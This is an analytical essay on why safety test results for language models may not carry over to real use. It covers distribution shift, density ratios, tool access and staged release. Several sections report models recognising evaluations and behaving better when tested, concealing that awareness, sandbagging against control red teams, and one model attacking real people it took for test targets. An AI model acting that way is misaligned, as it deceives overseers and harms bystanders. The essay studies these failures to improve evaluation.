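The certificates that researchers have computed for language models cover only the distribution behind their samples. Extending one to a general-purpose model, which people may use for anything, takes more than a larger sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, names three requirements for an inference from tests to use: enough tests to detect a difference, test inputs that represent real ones, and a pass that reflects a lasting property of the model and not just practice at passing. For guarantees under shift, the requirements about inputs and behaviour amount to five conditions:

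- The target distribution Q exists before release and doesn't depend on the model.
- The density ratio has a known limit, at least on the inputs where the model fails.
- The developer can estimate the distance from P to Q in time to act on it.
- The correct response to each input stays the same.
- The model responds to an input in a test as it would in use.

### Inputs that depend on the model

Releasing a model changes what people ask it. Users ask more of the questions it answers well, stop asking those it refuses, and look for wordings that get around its refusals. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of such feedback, replacing Q with D(θ), the distribution that arises when a developer deploys a model with parameters θ.

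Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts a long journey, so that a forecast of θ minutes leads to an actual journey of 45 − 0.5θ minutes. A developer who starts with a forecast of 20 and replaces it each week with the latest journey time gets forecasts of 35, 27.5, 31.25 and so on, which settle at 30, where forecast and journey agree. If drivers react more strongly and the journey takes 66 − 1.2θ minutes, a forecast of 29 leads to 31.2, then 28.6, then 31.7, and the error grows each week.

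Perdomo and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the parameters. Repeated retraining converges if ε is below γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward and β how fast its slope can change. The same ε would also give a certificate for replacing model θ with model θ′. If a graded loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, the new model's risk on its own traffic is at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖ higher than its risk on the old model's traffic. But nobody has measured ε for a chatbot, and the loss of a large neural network doesn't curve upward everywhere, so the retraining theorem doesn't cover such a network.

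An agent also changes its own inputs during a single task. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyse a model that imitates an expert. Suppose it errs with probability ε at each step, measured on the situations that the expert's own actions lead to. The first error can take it somewhere the expert would never have gone, and there it may fail at every later step. An error at step t then costs up to T − t + 1 of the T steps, so the expected number of failed steps is at most

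ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 500 failed steps. If errors had no effect on later inputs, the expected number would be one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a method that reduces the bound's growth to roughly linear in T when the learner can recover from its errors. In this method, an expert labels the right action in the situations the learner reaches, so it needs labelled data from Q.

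A cap on the density ratio avoids part of this objection because it doesn't need a fixed Q. Let Q_t be the distribution of the input at step t, given everything before it. If the density ratio of Q_t to P never exceeds M, the model's probability of failing at any step is at most M times its failure rate p under P. The expected number of failures over T steps is then at most TMp, even if users and the model's own past actions determine Q_t. This requires a stronger assumption, since the cap has to hold after every possible history, including histories that contain an error.

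### Ratios that multiply along a text

If a prompt has 2,000 tokens and at each position Q makes some tokens 1.01 times as likely as P does, the density ratio of the whole prompt can reach 1.01^2000, or about 4 × 10⁸. Multiplying a certified limit of 0.001 by that number gives an uninformative bound.

The largest ratio exaggerates this shift. Suppose tokens come in two kinds, each with probability 50% under P and independent of the others, and Q raises one kind to 50.5%. The ratio reaches 4 × 10⁸ only for a prompt made up entirely of the favoured kind, which practically never occurs. For the whole 2,000-token prompt, the KL divergence is 0.1, or 0.00005 per token, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.22. If the failure rate is 0.001 under P, the worst-case rate is again 0.0375 within that KL radius and 0.016 within that chi-squared radius.

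These gentler measures also fail when the change per token is larger. If Q raises the share of favoured tokens to 55%, the KL divergence of the whole prompt is 10, and a radius of 6.9 is enough to allow a failure rate of 100%. A domain classifier that only counts favoured tokens would be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

The best reply is that most of these differences have nothing to do with failure. Let F be the set of inputs on which the model fails. Then

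R_Q(f) = m · R_P(f), where m = Q(F)/P(F).

Only m matters, however large the ratios on other inputs are. A model that fails on one text in 1,000 whatever the mix of tokens has m = 1 under both shifts above. In the Welsh launch, m is 500.

A clean test contains no member of F, so a cap on m is a claim about inputs that the tester has never found, and evidence for it has to come from other failures. In Williams and colleagues' results, the factor of about 2.5 that remained when only the conversations were out of date is a cap on m for the shift from GPT-5.2's traffic to GPT-5.4's. With m = 2.5, a clean test of 3,000 prompts would certify a failure rate below 0.0025. But this result covers one pair of neighbouring releases and failures common enough to count in a few hundred thousand conversations, so it is weak evidence about a failure that nobody has yet seen.

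### Distances measured too late

Estimating the distance from P to Q without relying on someone's judgement requires inputs from Q, and there are none before release. In the Welsh launch, 3,000 real prompts would be enough to detect the shift, because about 150 of them would be in Welsh and a typical test contains none. But a service that answers a million prompts a day would have failed about 2,000 times by the end of the first hour.

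Developers can use traffic from an earlier model as a substitute. This gives the distance between two past populations, and next month's population may differ from both. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more within a deployment than between successive deployments. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of the variation within a deployment.

Another problem is that unlabelled traffic can hardly ever confirm an assumed radius, though it can refute one. A domain classifier that separates two samples of prompts shows that the populations are far apart, but at any realistic sample size, failing to separate them is almost no evidence that they are close.

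### The same request with new tools

If a user writes "Clear out last year's invoices," a chatbot without tools should explain how to do it, but an agent with access to the company's files should probably ask which invoices the user means, because it may not be able to restore deleted ones.

Whether giving a model file access after testing is a concept shift depends on what the tester records as the input. If the record contains only the user's message, the correct response to the same input has changed, and no guarantee that assumes covariate shift applies. If the record also lists the available tools, the message with file access is a new input outside the support of P, so the density ratio is infinite and the bounded-ratio condition fails instead.

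New powers also make mistakes more harmful. A user can still catch the error when an assistant suggests the wrong flight, but an agent that books the wrong flight has already spent the user's money. A certified failure rate of 0.001 can therefore remain valid while the harm per failure grows a hundredfold.

Someone decides when to add a new tool, so the developer can repeat the test with the tool before switching it on. This works less well for tools that third parties add or change. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their forecasts as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

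### Tests that a model can recognise

Most of the theorems treat the model as a fixed function of its input. A tester relies on this assumption when treating a passed test as evidence of how the model will behave in use. The inference fails if real inputs contain some cue that test inputs lack and the model behaves differently when that cue is present.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models before their release. Its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* describes one test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the same figure.

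The 96% alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from use, because a model that considered the possibility just as often in real conversations would get the same score. Williams and colleagues measured both sides for GPT-5.2:

| Share of conversations in which | Real traffic | Replayed real conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a detector answers "test" when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
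| the model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| the model reasons about its overseers | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means pursuing hidden aims, and reward hacking means gaming the score. The detector was a separate run of GPT-5.2 that received the whole conversation. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

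This detector is a domain classifier that labels 99.99% of the scheming tests and 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Its balanced error is therefore about 2.7%, and the total variation distance between the two populations is at least 0.946. For a model that never fails the tests, the additive upper bound on the failure rate in use is at least 94.6%.

For most shifts such a bound is far too pessimistic, because failures seldom fall exactly on the inputs that distinguish Q from P. They can do so when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises them as well as the detector does, never fails on conversations it takes for tests, and fails on one in 100 of those it takes for real. It would take only 0.01% of test conversations for real, so its failure rate on them would be one in a million, and 3,000 test conversations would show no failures 99.7% of the time. It would take 94.6% of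 real conversations for real, so its failure rate on those would be 0.0095, more than nine times the certified limit. The value of m would be about 9,500. Considering only the failing inputs would not help, because the model's own classification decides which inputs fail.

That model is hypothetical. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 can detect tests, not whether it behaves worse when it detects none. But models do seem to have this ability internally, without a separate detector. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on the open model Llama-3.3-70B. The probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts and also identified current safety evaluations as tests.

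Evidence about the effect on behaviour is more limited. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. Cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and models in real tests are rarely told so plainly that they are being tested.

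A model could also recognise every test and behave the same anyway. A certificate needs this property, which cheema (2026) calls evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. According to cheema, Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to some concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. A developer needs both to correct the measured failure rate.

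Reading what the model writes isn't a reliable way to tell whether it recognizes a test either. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Training can also increase evaluation awareness. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% on a kind of test that closely resembled its training data.

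More tests don't help against a model that settles on one policy for all of them. Kaur makes this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For example, suppose a safe model never fails and an unsafe one fails on one prompt in 1,000. If the tests are independent, the unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 of them without a failure, so a clean record is strong evidence that a model is safe. Now suppose the unsafe model has a 90% chance of recognising the whole evaluation and behaving well throughout. It then has at least a 90% chance of a clean record, however many prompts the tester runs, so a clean record lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by at most a tenth.

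### Situations too dangerous to sample

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gives the most general form of the argument against testing in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Developers improve a model by letting it act, recording whether the result was bad, and adjusting the model. This can't work for actions that would kill or deceive the people recording the results, so developers have to train and test in safe situations, and good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous ones that nobody has sampled. Yudkowsky expects the shift between the two to be large because a more intelligent system has options and ways of reasoning that weaker systems lacked. He also argues that the first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again.

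Dangerous situations have probability zero under P and positive probability under Q, so the density ratio is infinite. Collecting labels from Q would cause the harm that the guarantee is supposed to prevent. This is worse than the Welsh case, where the missing prompts were only rare and anybody could have written one. The argument shows that a guarantee needs some further assumption, but not that every such assumption is false, and the published replies are mostly attempts to find a plausible one.

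In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argues that developers can learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. He also compares training to animal breeding. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, those traits would quite plausibly last across the whole range of present human behaviour and break down only far beyond it. This is an assumption about how a trait generalises, of the same type as smoothness or a transfer exponent. The analogy makes the assumption more believable but does not quantify it.

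Developers rely on similar reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with the company's earlier models, that its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment in all contexts. The limitations it lists include that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

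Another reply is that testers can simulate a dangerous situation safely, because a model responds to the text and data it receives, not to the consequences. If a simulated power station produces the same readings and messages as a real one, then the input has positive probability under P, and the model's response to it is evidence. This reply works to the extent that the model can't tell the simulation from reality, so it depends on test awareness.

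Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence about its alignment than bad behaviour is.

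Another line of research tries to avoid relying on good behaviour transferring from tests to deployment. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) ask whether safeguards such as monitoring would prevent harm even if the model tried to evade them, and they have a red team play the hostile model. This approach instead requires that the red team attack at least as well as the real model could in deployment. Developers can measure a model's abilities more easily than its intentions, but a model that deliberately underperforms in tests would undermine this requirement too.

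### Tests drawn from real use

The most direct remedy is to make P resemble Q by taking the test inputs from real traffic, as Williams and colleagues do when they replay old conversations with a new model. In the table above, the detector labels the replayed conversations as tests about as often as it does real ones. This does not bound the distance between P and Q, because another detector might distinguish them better, but replaying does remove the cues that the detector used to identify the other tests.

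The replay's forecasts are more useful to a developer worried about sudden changes than their average accuracy suggests. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts picked because they had caused trouble before. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed.

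Tools remain the hardest part, because an unreleased model must not act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

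Replaying traffic does not address several of the conditions. The method produces one reply at a time, so it can't fully reproduce how users and the model adapt to each other, although simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample excluded business accounts, outside developers' applications and conversations with attached files. Replayed conversations also can't contain requests that only a new ability would prompt. Only the developer has the traffic, so outsiders have to use older public collections.

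### Staged release and restricted domains

Staged release lets some people use the model before others, which can supply the missing sample from Q. If the first users are a random 1% of all users, their traffic has the same distribution as everyone's would have that week. A sample of 3,000 conversations with no failures, one per user, then certifies a failure rate below 0.001 for that week's whole population. If the first users are volunteers, business partners or other early adopters, their conversations give no limit on the failure rate for everyone, because the ratio cap extends a test result from a broad population to the groups within it but not from a narrow population to a broader one.

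Random selection can't account for next month's events, or for attackers who turn up only once the product is popular, but it does limit the number of failures in the meantime. A service that would answer a million prompts a day answers 10,000 at the 1% stage, so a failure rate of 0.001 means ten failures a day instead of 1,000. This reduction helps only if each individual failure is tolerable.

A developer can also shrink Q. Operators of self-driving services do this by defining an operational design domain, meaning the places, roads and weather in which the vehicles may drive themselves. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, regard the domain as part of the safety claim, not a qualification to add later. They discuss a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by the robotaxi company Waymo without a human driver against a benchmark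 for human drivers. The comparison is valid only for matching places, roads and conditions. Even there, proving a difference in rare, severe crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles.

Lin and colleagues also warn that incident reports from a deployed product depend on what the operator happens to log, and that raw counts grow with use. A model with twice as many incidents as another may have ten times as many users, and so fewer incidents per user.

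An operator can limit a language model to a narrow domain, such as questions about a bank's credit cards, and use a filter to block everything else. The bank's assistant then has a defensible P and Q, but it is no longer a general-purpose model. If a share η of the traffic that passes the filter comes from outside the domain, the certified limit rises by at most η.

### Claims for every use with a ratio of at most M

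A developer who can't describe Q can still publish a conditional claim and let each user check the condition. For the test of 3,000 prompts without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than M prompts in 1,000 in every use where no prompt is more than M times as likely as in the test. The correct answers, the tools and the model's way of responding must also be the same as in the test.

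This form can also absorb a share of entirely new inputs. Suppose a fraction η of real use is unlike anything in the test, and the rest respects the cap. The worst case is that the model fails on everything new, so the limit becomes

(1 − η) · M · 0.001 + η.

| Cap on the familiar part | Nothing new | 1% new | 5% new |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| M = 10 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
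| M = 100 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.145 |

In this formula, only η accounts for open-ended shift. An operator can measure part of η without labels, for example by finding the share of requests that involve a tool newer than the test. When that share passes 1%, new inputs contribute at least as much to the limit as familiar inputs do at M = 10, and more tests from the old P barely lower the limit.

The claim is only useful if the developer also publishes what the test contained, such as the shares of each language, subject and tool. A company planning the launch in Wales could then divide its expected 5% share of Welsh prompts by the 0.01% share in the test and get a ratio of 500. The certified limit would be 0.5, which is useless as a guarantee but a good reason to ask for more tests. Some large ratios would still not show up in the published shares. For example, if Welsh medical questions were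 even rarer in the test, their ratio could be much higher than the ratio for Welsh as a whole.

The cap must also apply to the same unit as the test. If the developer tested single messages, and each message in a ten-message conversation has a ratio of at most 2 given the messages before it, the whole conversation can have a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A claim about whole conversations or agent tasks needs a test of 3,000 whole conversations or tasks. It also requires judging whether each one failed as a whole, which is harder than judging one reply.

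An operator can enforce the cap, as the designer of a quantilizer can, by answering only enough prompts of each kind to stay within M times the tested share and refusing the rest. With M = 10, Welsh could make up at most 0.1% of the prompts that the service answers, so the operator would have to turn away about 98% of its Welsh users. The limit of 0.01 would then hold, since the true failure rate on answered prompts would be 0.001. Adding a few Welsh prompts to the test would be easier, and the first one would fail.
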